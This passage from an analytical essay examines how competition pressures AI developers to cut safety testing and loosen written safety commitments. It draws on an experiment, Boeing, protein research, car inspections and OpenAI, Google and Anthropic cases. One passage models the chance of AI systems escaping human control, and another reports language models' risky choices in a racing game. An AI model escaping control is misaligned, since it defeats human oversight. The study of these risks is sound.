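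Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time both in the group with a maximum risk of 60% and in the group with a maximum risk of 90%. Their general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, did not significantly predict how often they chose Unsafe. Domingos and Han had registered the opposite as their main predictions, expecting players to be more careful at the higher risk and attitude to risk to predict their choices.

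The researchers added the 10% group after seeing some of these results. Its players chose Unsafe 64% of the time, which was significantly more than the others in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that controlled for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The groups also differed in makeup, with South Africans accounting for 69% of the players in the 10% group and only 23% in the 60% group.

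The maximum risk may have had so little effect because players could win without taking much of it. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe move was enough to win. In a nine-round race, that move carried only a 10% chance of a setback, even in the 90% group, and raised a player's expected earnings from 59 points to about 99.

Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 players. The clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had just done so. In the simplest regression that included the rival's last move, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if that move was Unsafe. A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move would have about a 70% chance after an Unsafe one.

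This result needs some caution, because researchers who search their data for patterns will sometimes find one by chance. Domingos and Han had registered in advance a type of analysis that allows for some pairs being more reckless overall than others. In that analysis, the link was weaker and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). The analysis may be too strict, though, because the researchers matched players at random. Some pairs may have become more reckless because the players copied each other, and adjusting for differences between pairs would then hide part of the effect.

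The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Four of the main regressions included the players' positions in the race. In two of them, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, though neither result was significant. In the other two, the effect of position could depend on what both players had just done. After a round in which both had chosen Safe, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this was significant in only one of the two regressions, and only barely (p = 0.048). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, however, those who were ahead were estimated to be more likely to choose it again.

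The experiment also can't show how much difference competition makes, because everyone in it had a rival. It didn't include harm to others either, since a setback hurt only the winner. The results tentatively support the idea that one developer's corner-cutting encourages another's when the stakes are small, but a new experiment should test this pattern.

### Evolutionary models and language models

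Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model of the game. It keeps the three strategies from Han's earlier model and adds a fourth, which starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival's last move. If players imitate success reliably, always choosing Unsafe does best when the maximum risk is 10%, starting with Unsafe and then copying does best at 60%, and starting with Safe and then copying does best at 90%.

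*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up co-written by Domingos and Han, reports that under these conditions the model predicts 98% Unsafe moves at a maximum risk of 60% and 2% at 90%. Real players showed no such drop. To match the players' behaviour, Domingos and Han had to assume that people imitate success only weakly and often change strategy at random. The model shows how copying could keep an unsafe race going, but adds little evidence that it does.

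In the follow-up, seven language models also played the game. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average of 56%, but it responded little to its rival. When Pham and colleagues tried to predict each player's next move, the rival's last move supplied 48% of the predictive information for people and only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano.

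The 43% figure for Claude Opus 5 does not reflect a strong reaction to rivals. The model almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Because it was playing against itself, the two players' moves matched without either having to respond to the other. It is also easy to mistake matching moves by companies for reactions to each other. Two developers that speed up together may be copying each other, or they may both be responding to the same new technique or the same eager investors.

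Instructions affected the language models more than anything in the race did. Describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised the share of Unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models tested this way. A sensible-looking move also doesn't prove that a model understands the game. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could work out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Language models are therefore poor substitutes for people in studies of racing, though their choices will still matter if companies let them make such decisions.

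### Google's response to ChatGPT

Google announced its chatbot LaMDA in May 2021 but let only a limited number of people try it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to *The New York Times*, it did so partly because some of its executives worried that a rival would release a chatbot first. If so, OpenAI was reacting in part to a move it only anticipated.

At a staff meeting that December, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, said the company had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because wrong answers would do more damage to its reputation, CNBC reported. About a week later, *The New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". In January, the newspaper described Google's plans to unveil more than 20 new products that year, to create a "green lane" for faster reviews of whether AI products were fair and ethical, and to "recalibrate"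 how much risk it would accept.

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. An advertisement for Bard contained a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and when this came out on 8 February, Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told an interviewer, referring to Google, that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Bard opened to the public in the United States and Britain in March.

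ChatGPT's popularity showed that millions of people would happily use a chatbot that often got things wrong. Google's engineers already knew most of what chatbots could do, but the public was evidently more forgiving of errors than Google had feared. This weakened Google's commercial reason for waiting to release its own chatbot, although the problem of inaccurate answers remained.

The case that Google acted because of its rivals is fairly strong by the three tests for a race-driven change. Google acted soon after its rivals did. It had held back a similar product for a year and a half, which suggests that it would have waited longer if they had not moved. Nobody had found that chatbots were less likely to mislead people than Google had thought.

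But Google's earlier caution was partly financial, because a chatbot that answers questions directly threatens the advertisements beside search results. Google also remained somewhat cautious, launching Bard as an experiment with a waiting list. The fall in its share price shows that investors can punish a careless launch, though they may have been punishing Google for looking slow. The case shows how quickly a launch can change a rival's schedule, but because the dangers were mostly false answers and embarrassment, it does not show how a company would behave if it feared a catastrophe.

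### How race talk can create a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treat the story of an AI race as a danger alongside the race itself. They warn that the story could encourage corner-cutting on safety and increase the risk of conflict. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) draws on their work to argue that a race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes precautions less likely.

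Fudenberg and Koh's model shows how this could happen. When danger is in the model's middle range, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Talk that changes these expectations can then move the firms from pacing to racing, even if the technology and what each firm wants stay the same.

Race talk also persuades people at home, who then do things that rivals can't dismiss as mere talk. At a July 2025 event called "Winning the AI Race", President Trump declared that America had started the race and was going to win it, according to Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025). The legal affairs site Lawfare quotes Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, as saying that military AI would be a race in which "speed wins", and that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people want. Hegseth was ordering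 the armed forces to put AI into a variety of military systems at the time, and a Chinese official would have to take that order seriously even if he doubted the speech.

Some of those who say the US is in an AI race with China benefit from the claim. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting it in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. According to The Wire China, American AI companies have used the same argument to ask for more energy infrastructure, the removal of state regulations and access to copyrighted data. The claim may still be true, but the companies' interest in it is a good reason to ask for independent evidence.

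Experts disagree about how real the race is. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* that American companies are racing towards AGI while China prioritizes long-term development. If so, the United States may be repeating the mistake of the missile gap, when it overestimated the Soviet missile force. The historian Ferguson (2026) sees two real and "barely controlled" races, one between a handful of companies and one between the United States and China. Both could be partly right, since China can compete hard to sell and use AI without trying to be the first to build AGI.

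It is harder to show that talk caused any of this. China had already announced ambitious goals for leadership in AI when Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote their paper, so later American speeches cannot have started the competition, though they may have sped it up or changed its aim. Proving that they did would require evidence that Chinese officials changed their plans because of what they heard from Washington. Such evidence may stay secret for decades, as much of the intelligence on Soviet missiles did.

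## How funding and deadlines cut the time for safety work

When a developer brings a launch forward to answer a rival, testing is the easiest work to cut. Developers can't test a whole product until it is nearly finished, so testing comes last and every earlier delay shortens it, even if no one at the company decides that safety matters less. Suppose a company allows ten months to build a product and two to test it. If building takes one month longer than planned and the launch date stays the same, a 10% overrun in building halves the time for testing.

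The company could delay the launch instead, but how easily it can do so depends partly on how it is funded. A profitable company with modest costs can usually wait a month. A company that has raised billions on a forecast of rapid growth needs new products to meet that forecast, and it may have to meet it to raise more money.

### Dependence on investors and suppliers of compute

Frontier AI developers spend far more on compute than a young company could earn from its first customers. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that the resulting dependence on outside money overrides the founders' intentions. A safety-minded developer has to stay at the frontier to attract researchers and understand the most capable models. Only large technology companies and, to a lesser extent, big investors can pay for that. These backers answer to their own shareholders, so they are unlikely to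 put billions into a model that the developer might withhold out of caution. They could fund a less cautious rival instead, or build a model themselves.

The argument holds even if no founder ever compromises on safety, because if backers stop funding cautious developers, only those that put profit first will remain at the frontier.

Hermle and Leicht's main example is the attempt by OpenAI's board to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. The board belonged to a non-profit, had the legal power to choose the chief executive, and had no duty to make money for investors. Microsoft, which had invested billions and supplied OpenAI's compute, had no seat on the board. But it offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and it could provide the salaries and chips they needed. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

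This is weaker evidence than it appears. The board never clearly explained its decision, and the company's interim chief executive said the board had not dismissed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Employees also had a financial reason to want him back, because they were about to sell some of their shares at a high price. The terms investors negotiate are better evidence that they shape a developer's plans. When SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI in 2025, it reserved the right to invest less if the company had not restructured its for-profit arm by the end of the year.

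Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* treats Anthropic's 2026 decision to drop its pause pledge as confirming Hermle and Leicht's prediction. But Hermle and Leicht's claim that developers have to *maximise* profit is too strong. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes how Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, out of concern about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A developer that many investors want to fund can afford some decisions like this, but one that is short of money and falling behind has much less choice.

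Projects that don't need to raise money from investors also face pressure to hurry. Google can pay for AI from its own profits, yet it rushed out Bard to protect those profits. The Manhattan Project had no investors, but its managers feared what Congress would say if they had nothing to show for the money.

### Races to publish protein structures

Outsiders seldom learn how long an AI company spent on its tests, let alone how good the tests were, but in structural biology they can measure both the speed and the quality of the work. Scientists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, along with the date they collected their data and several measures of how well the structure fits the data. Whoever publishes a structure first gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the archive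 to test whether scientists who fear being beaten to publication do worse work.

They could not observe fear directly, so they estimated how attractive each protein was as a target by predicting how many citations its structure would receive. The predictions used facts available before anyone had solved the structure, such as the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about the protein. Proteins at the 90th percentile of this ranking were 60% more likely to have rival teams racing for them than those at the 10th. Scientists finished the more attractive structures over two months sooner, but the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average structure down to roughly the bottom quarter.

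Important proteins might also be harder to work on. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, which are publicly funded to fill gaps in the archive. These groups have less reason to worry about coming second, because they publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, while other scientists publish on more than four fifths. The groups' quality also fell as proteins became more important, but only about 40% as steeply as other scientists' did. Competition probably explains much of the difference.

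Teams that actually had a rival finished about five months sooner than other teams, but their structures were not measurably worse, which fits less neatly with the other results. Hill and Stein reply that quality depends on whether scientists *believe* they have a rival, and that the record of actual races is a poor guide to those beliefs. They did find lower quality when they used an indirect measure of competition. Structures of human proteins, which attract more competition because of their medical uses, were worse than those of proteins from other species. This comparison assumes that competition is the only reason for the difference in quality.

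In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly told them that another team was either very likely or very unlikely to be working on the same thing. Those with a likely rival expected to finish in 11 months instead of 17, but scored only 3.4% lower on a list of quality checks, with somewhat larger cuts to repeat and supporting experiments. This suggests that a schedule can shrink by a third without losing a third of its checks, though the result relies on scientists' predictions of their own behavior.

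Scientists can hurry even when a race has more than one winner. Hill and Stein found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025) that teams that lose a race receive 21% fewer citations, so they still get most of the reward.

Later teams repaired most of the damage by solving the same structures again, typically for about $120,000 each. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Doing the work carefully the first time would have cost less, but at least the structures could be solved again.

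### Lenient inspectors

Competition can also make testers more lenient without shortening the test. In New York State, private garages check whether cars meet emissions standards. The state restricts the price of a test, so garages cannot compete by charging less. They can still attract drivers by passing cars that should fail, and then earn money from servicing and repairs. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010 (*Customer-Driven Misconduct*, 2013).

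About 93% of the cars passed. Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, after the researchers allowed for the car's model, age and mileage. This small effect is equivalent to passing about one in every hundred cars that should have failed.

The pattern still looks like cheating. Garages that tested only their owners' vehicles, such as those run by police departments and electricity companies, did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. At the remaining garages, competition mainly affected tests of cars built before 2001, which were easier to manipulate. New garages, which badly needed customers, responded about four times as strongly to nearby competitors as established ones.

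Barahona, Montero and Skorin explain in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (2026) why the effect in New York was so small. They studied more than 15 million inspections in Chile, where the government decides how many companies may test cars in each area. When a competitor arrived, the existing company's emissions pass rate for older cars rose from 90% to about 95%, roughly halving the share it rejected. The change was largest where a monopoly ended, and further competitors added little. The researchers repeated the New York analysis in Santiago, which already had several companies, and found virtually no effect.

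The leniency also increased air pollution, by about 20% in places where a competitor entered. Barahona and colleagues found no increase in road accidents, however. They suggest that drivers care about faulty brakes and get them repaired even when the inspector is lenient.

An inspection garage passes a polluting car to please the driver. An AI developer testing its own model is in effect both the garage and the driver. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety framework, said the framework had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted by Gallagher), though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Outside evaluators would remove part of the problem, but if developers could choose among them, the evaluators would have the same reason to be lenient as the garages. Barahona and colleagues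 propose assigning each driver to an inspection station, and a regulator could assign evaluators to developers in the same way.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its short-haul jet with more efficient engines, and airlines ordered hundreds within months. Boeing had been leaning towards designing a completely new aircraft. In July 2011 American Airlines, a long-standing Boeing customer, agreed to buy 260 Airbus jets. The next month Boeing's board approved a quicker option, the 737 MAX, which put new engines on a design from the 1960s.

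Updating an old aircraft also let Boeing offer airlines cheap training. Pilots who already flew the 737 would need only a computer course and no simulator time. This made the aircraft cheaper to operate and helped win orders, according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. It also made requiring more training expensive for Boeing. Courthouse News describes a 2011 contract under which Southwest Airlines would pay $1 million less per aircraft if its pilots needed additional training.

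The new engines were larger and sat in a different place, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which relied on a single sensor at a time and could push the nose down without any command from the pilots. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings set off MCAS repeatedly on two new aircraft, one in Indonesia and one in Ethiopia. Both crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

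The fullest official account of the pressure inside Boeing is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the programme, called it an "excitement generator" but agreed that it was meant to remind people of the schedule. In 2012, to save money, Boeing cut 2,000 hours from its regression tests of the aircraft's electronics. These tests check that changes have not broken something that used to work. Boeing also considered cutting 3,000 hours of support for flight tests and 8,000 hours of simulator work. A year later, managers rejected a safety feature that would have given pilots a second estimate of their airspeed, because of its cost and because it might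 have required simulator training.

The training target also influenced what Boeing told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had to certify the aircraft. The minutes of a June 2013 meeting record a warning that if staff emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". Those at the meeting agreed to describe it as an addition to an existing system. In March 2016 Leverkuhn and the chief engineer approved a more powerful version of MCAS. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the new version. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

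Competition explains much of this. Boeing chose the MAX because of Airbus, and without a rival it would have had little reason to promise Southwest a discount. Boeing also still had reason to worry about MCAS. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that a pilot will respond within four seconds. Boeing did not report the simulator result to the FAA, and the rules did not require it to.

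But delays only partly explain the reduced testing of the MAX. Boeing planned the cut years before the launch to save money, and it is unclear whether those 2,000 hours would have exposed the fault. The simulator test in 2012 had already shown how dangerous the software could be. More testing is of limited use when a company has a financial reason not to act on the results.

Investigators also disagree about how much Boeing's senior managers were to blame. In January 2021 the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a federal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. The Justice Department blamed two technical pilots and said senior management had not facilitated the misconduct. A jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial. The House report places much more of the blame on management and the FAA. It also notes that the crew of the Indonesian aircraft's previous flight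 had overcome the same fault but had not recorded how, so the next crew lacked information that might have saved them.

### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

AI safety researchers need chips as well as time. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people, and said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this work over four years. This was unusually precise for a safety commitment, but outsiders did not know how much compute OpenAI had secured and could not check how much the team received. The pledge also covered only compute OpenAI had already secured, so if its total compute grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of the new total.

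In May 2024 *Fortune*, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, reported that OpenAI's Superalignment team had never received anything close to the 20% of computing power the company had promised it, and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. By then the team's two leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved it, moving its remaining members to other groups.

OpenAI answered that August. Altman wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety work "across the entire company". In a letter to several senators, OpenAI said it had never intended the promise to apply only to one team. The original announcement supports each side a little. OpenAI promised the compute in the same sentence that introduced the new team, but also said it expected many teams to contribute.

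The company-wide promise is more generous in that it appears to grow with OpenAI's compute. It is also easier to keep, since "safety" can include work that OpenAI would do anyway to improve its products, such as stopping a chatbot from giving offensive answers. Outsiders cannot verify either version without published accounts.

If *Fortune*'s sources were right, the safety team lost a competition for chips inside OpenAI, but this does not prove that rivalry with other companies was the cause. After ChatGPT's success, OpenAI needed the same chips to serve millions of users, and a company with no rivals might also have put paying customers first.

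### From months of testing to days

OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. According to *The Washington Post*, OpenAI squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, into one week to meet a launch date its leaders had already chosen. One person told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

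In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, when it had previously allowed months. The report cited eight people familiar with the process, some of whom blamed competition. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and had tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, thought the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

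OpenAI's reply is reasonable but incomplete. A computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, so a week of testing in 2025 may have covered more than a week in 2023. But automated tests check for dangers that somebody has already thought of. Finding unexpected ones takes people with time to explore, which GPT-4's testers had but their successors apparently did not.

According to the same report, developers also often run safety tests on an earlier version of a model than the one they release. OpenAI said that the versions it had tested were basically identical to the final ones. A dispute over Google in February 2026 shows why this matters. Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its safety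 framework to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance, so Gallagher's organisation, which monitors AI companies' safety policies, asked whether Google had published any.

A Google spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, whose existing evaluations still applied. The spokesperson later added that further tests by Google had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this new model, which would mean that the public used it for a week while Google cited tests of its predecessor. Google may well have done the further tests before the launch, but outsiders could not tell because it had not published them.

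Little else is known about how long developers tested their models in 2026. That July, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, had seven experts grade nine AI companies for an index with 37 indicators, none of them devoted to how long testing lasted. For risk assessment, the experts gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+, Meta a D+, xAI a D−, and the other four companies an F. OpenAI came top because it ran a wide range of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers. The institute recommended that OpenAI assess the dangers of internal use before its staff start using a model widely, rather than afterwards.

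The public record therefore does not show whether testing has become shorter since 2025. OpenAI has since introduced reviews that a model must pass before release, and says they are slowing the company down. But developers now release models so often that many would be out of date before release if they were tested for six months, as GPT-4 was.

### When customers pay for safety

Companies don't always neglect safety, because funding and deadlines aren't the only things that influence them. Even Hermle and Leicht accept that a safe and reliable model is often the best product. A reputation for safety can also help a company recruit, as Amodei's account of Anthropic suggests.

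The Future of Life Institute's grades give this view some support. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the most commercially successful AI developers, received the three highest overall grades, though the best was only a C+. But their success may have led to the higher grades, since a richer company can afford a larger safety team.

The grades also differed by type of danger. On current harms, a category that covers privacy and how models behave in everyday use, Anthropic received a B− and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. On preventing AI from threatening humanity's survival, no company scored above a D+. The experts may have applied a tougher standard to the second category. But one would also expect this gap if customers rewarded companies for preventing the harms they notice.

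Liability works unevenly for a similar reason. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they say chatbots encouraged, which gives both companies a strong reason to make their chatbots respond better to people in distress. No one can sue over a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Regulators could impose penalties in advance, but California's Senate Bill 53 caps them at $1 million per violation. Gallagher points out that this would matter little to OpenAI, which investors valued at $730 billion in early 2026.

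### What made aviation different

Commercial aviation is the strongest example of an industry that became safer while its companies competed fiercely. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22, a period that includes both MAX crashes. Between those periods, the American government stopped controlling fares and routes, and many other countries followed, so airlines competed more as flying became safer.

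Part of the explanation is that nobody can hide a crash. The public learns which airline and manufacturer were involved, and passengers can book with someone else. A crash may also frighten people away from other airlines, so each company has an interest in its rivals' safety. The industry therefore bears part of the hazard externality described earlier, through lost sales.

Crashes were also frequent enough and limited enough for the industry to learn from them. Independent investigators published what had gone wrong, and every manufacturer could use their findings. The buyers were experts too. An airline keeps an aircraft for decades, employs engineers who understand it, and has pilots whose own safety depends on it.

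Above all, a manufacturer cannot sell an airliner until a regulator has certified the design. Rivals must pass the same tests, so none can gain time by skipping them. The FAA certified the MAX despite its flaws after handing much of this work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. Like the New York garages, these employees were checking work for a company that wanted it to pass. In a 2016 survey of them, which a whistleblower gave to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. When the FAA later surveyed its own staff, 43% of respondents thought it delegated too much to industry.

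Aviation's other protections worked, but only after two crashes. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days of the second crash, and the FAA did not let it fly again for 20 months. The crisis cost Boeing more than $20 billion, far more than it could have saved by cutting 2,000 hours of tests. A penalty that large should make any manufacturer more careful in future.

AI developers face few of these conditions. Customers cannot inspect a model the way an airline's engineers inspect an aircraft, and a harmful answer may go unnoticed or be hard to trace to its source. Governments have begun to intervene. In June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model on national security grounds, within days of its release. Under rules like aviation's, a regulator would have had to approve the model before anyone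 could use it.

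## How written safety commitments are loosened

Where no regulator has to approve a model, a developer is limited mainly by its own written commitments. These commitments, like OpenAI's promise to stop competing, are easiest to make early, when the developer gives up little by making them and they can help it win over recruits, investors and officials.

### Why early promises are hard to keep

Suppose a young company promises to pause for six months if one of its models could help a novice make a biological weapon. It estimates a 20% chance of this happening within a few years and expects a pause to cost $100 million, so the promise has an expected cost of $20 million. The trust the promise brings may be worth that much. Three years later, the company is twenty times as large, and one of its models gains this ability. Keeping the promise is now certain to cost about $2 billion. The company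 has already received most of the benefits of making the promise, so its main remaining reason to keep it is to protect its reputation.

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The plan that looked best at the start no longer looks best when the time comes to carry it out. The usual remedy is to give somebody else control, as Odysseus did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them not to release him. Karnofsky (2026) acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people easily got the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to the mast, and that the company was responsible for that impression. But Anthropic could always change the policy. Its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors. The company must publish each new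 version by the day it takes effect, but these rules don't limit what the new version may promise.

By July 2026 Anthropic had issued nine versions of the policy in less than three years, five of them since that February. Frequent revision is not a bad sign in itself, because nobody in 2023 knew much about how to write such a document. But some revisions came at times that suited the company. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic decided that its next set of safeguards, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Until then, the only insiders it had excluded were the most sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under those safeguards.

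Anthropic explained that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk, and that dangerous users were more likely to get around a model's safeguards than to steal it. That may well be right, but Anthropic relaxed the ASL-3 standard just before it had to meet it. Karnofsky says some staff had expected the standard to stop even technical employees with authorised access, which he thinks was unrealistic in the time available.

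### From unilateral promises to competitor-contingent clauses

Anthropic's original framework of September 2023 let the company loosen its restrictions in response to a rival only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a "clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover any rival that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that the extra risk would be "small". If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act.

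Other developers added similar wording in 2025, as Williams and colleagues show by comparing successive versions of their frameworks. OpenAI's first framework had no clause tying its commitments to competitors' conduct, but the April 2025 version allowed the company to "adjust accordingly" the safeguards it required in response to a rival's conduct. OpenAI attached more conditions than Anthropic had. It would have to rigorously confirm the rival's conduct, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

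Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, had no such clause either. In February 2025 the company wrote that whether it followed its framework might depend on whether others "across the field adopt similar protocols". It removed that line in September but kept a passage that allows it to lower its security if a model is no more capable than publicly available ones with weaker security, so the deletion changed less than it might seem.

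By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen developers with published frameworks referred to rivals' risk levels, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft and Amazon did so only loosely, by comparing their models with tools already available. Meta went further, stating that a model reached its "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Taken literally, this means that if two companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, neither would be critical. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applies the rule in practice.

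Pressure was not the only reason for these clauses. METR, which helped develop the idea of safety frameworks, recommended something similar in 2023 because it feared that cautious developers would slow down while reckless ones rushed ahead. But METR wanted developers to tell their employees, their boards and the authorities that their work was no longer safe if they used the exception. That admission would have been embarrassing enough to discourage casual use. Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea, now thinks the language was too dire, partly because evidence about AI risk has turned out to be so ambiguous.

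### What a developer has to know about its rivals

The argument for a competitor-contingent clause is that refusing to give dangerous help through one chatbot achieves little if anyone can get it from another. To rely on this argument, a developer has to judge whether a rival's model is as dangerous as its own, whether the rival's safeguards are weaker, and whether relaxing its own safeguards would leave the total risk much the same. Williams and colleagues point out that the frameworks do not explain how to make any of these judgements.

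Developers struggle to judge even their own models, let alone their rivals', although some have helped by testing each other's models. A developer that overestimates a rival's model may relax its own safeguards in response to a danger that doesn't exist.

Safeguards are even harder to compare. Companies keep some secret from competitors and from people who would try to get around them. Others take effect during training, so an outsider testing the finished model may not notice them. Two companies can also get equally good protection from different methods. Developers do not seem to have rigorous ways of measuring how well their own safeguards work, so they are unlikely to measure anyone else's accurately.

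How much a second unguarded model adds to total risk depends on the kind of danger. For a terrorist seeking a biological weapon, it makes a difference unless the terrorist already knows about the first model, can easily use it, and would gain nothing by combining the two. Williams and colleagues doubt that any of these conditions holds. A terrorist may try the most famous chatbot, for example, even if an obscure one would be more helpful.

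Accidents increase with the number of users. Suppose a careless chatbot gives fatal medical advice to one user in a million. A company with 10 million users would cause 10 deaths. If a rival with 200 million users then relaxed its safeguards to the same level, it would cause another 200 deaths, though it could truthfully say that it was no more careless than the first company.

For loss of control, a second dangerous model can add as much risk as the first. If each has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%. The risk could be higher if escaped models helped each other. The argument for loosening safeguards when competitors lack them is therefore most plausible when users can easily substitute one model for another, and weakest for the catastrophes that worry AI developers most.

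The developer making these judgements would also save time and money by reaching the answer that lets it loosen its commitments. Even an honest developer could get them wrong, because people tend to think well of their own precautions and badly of their competitors'.

### How small increases add up

A competitor-contingent clause can lower standards even if every judgement made under it is accurate, because the least careful developer can set the standard for everyone else. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival does little to limit this, since a developer can keep such a promise by being slightly more protective than the least careful one.

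Standards can also fall gradually. Suppose ten developers in turn relax their safeguards, each raising the total risk by 5% and calling the increase negligible. The risk is then about 63% above its original level (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). No one approved an increase that large, because each developer compared its own decision with the risk its predecessors had left behind.

A fixed baseline would make the total increase in risk easier to see. If every developer compared the risk with its level before the first change, the fifth developer would see that its decision brought the total increase to 28%, and might find that harder to call negligible. Developers could, for example, use the models available in 2023 as the baseline. Somebody would still have to monitor the total, which no regulator currently does for the whole industry.

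The law might discourage some of these decisions. Williams and colleagues compare AI developers with asbestos mines. Suppose a worker develops a fatal disease after working at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine could argue that its own dust made no difference, but some courts would still hold all five liable. A developer that introduced a safeguard and then removed it would also find it hard to claim that the harm was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues did not attempt a full legal analysis, so their argument gives companies reason to worry but does not predict how courts would rule.

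### What Anthropic dropped and added in 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its framework with a rewritten third version. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, a summary of a *TIME* report, Amodei and the board approved the new version unanimously.

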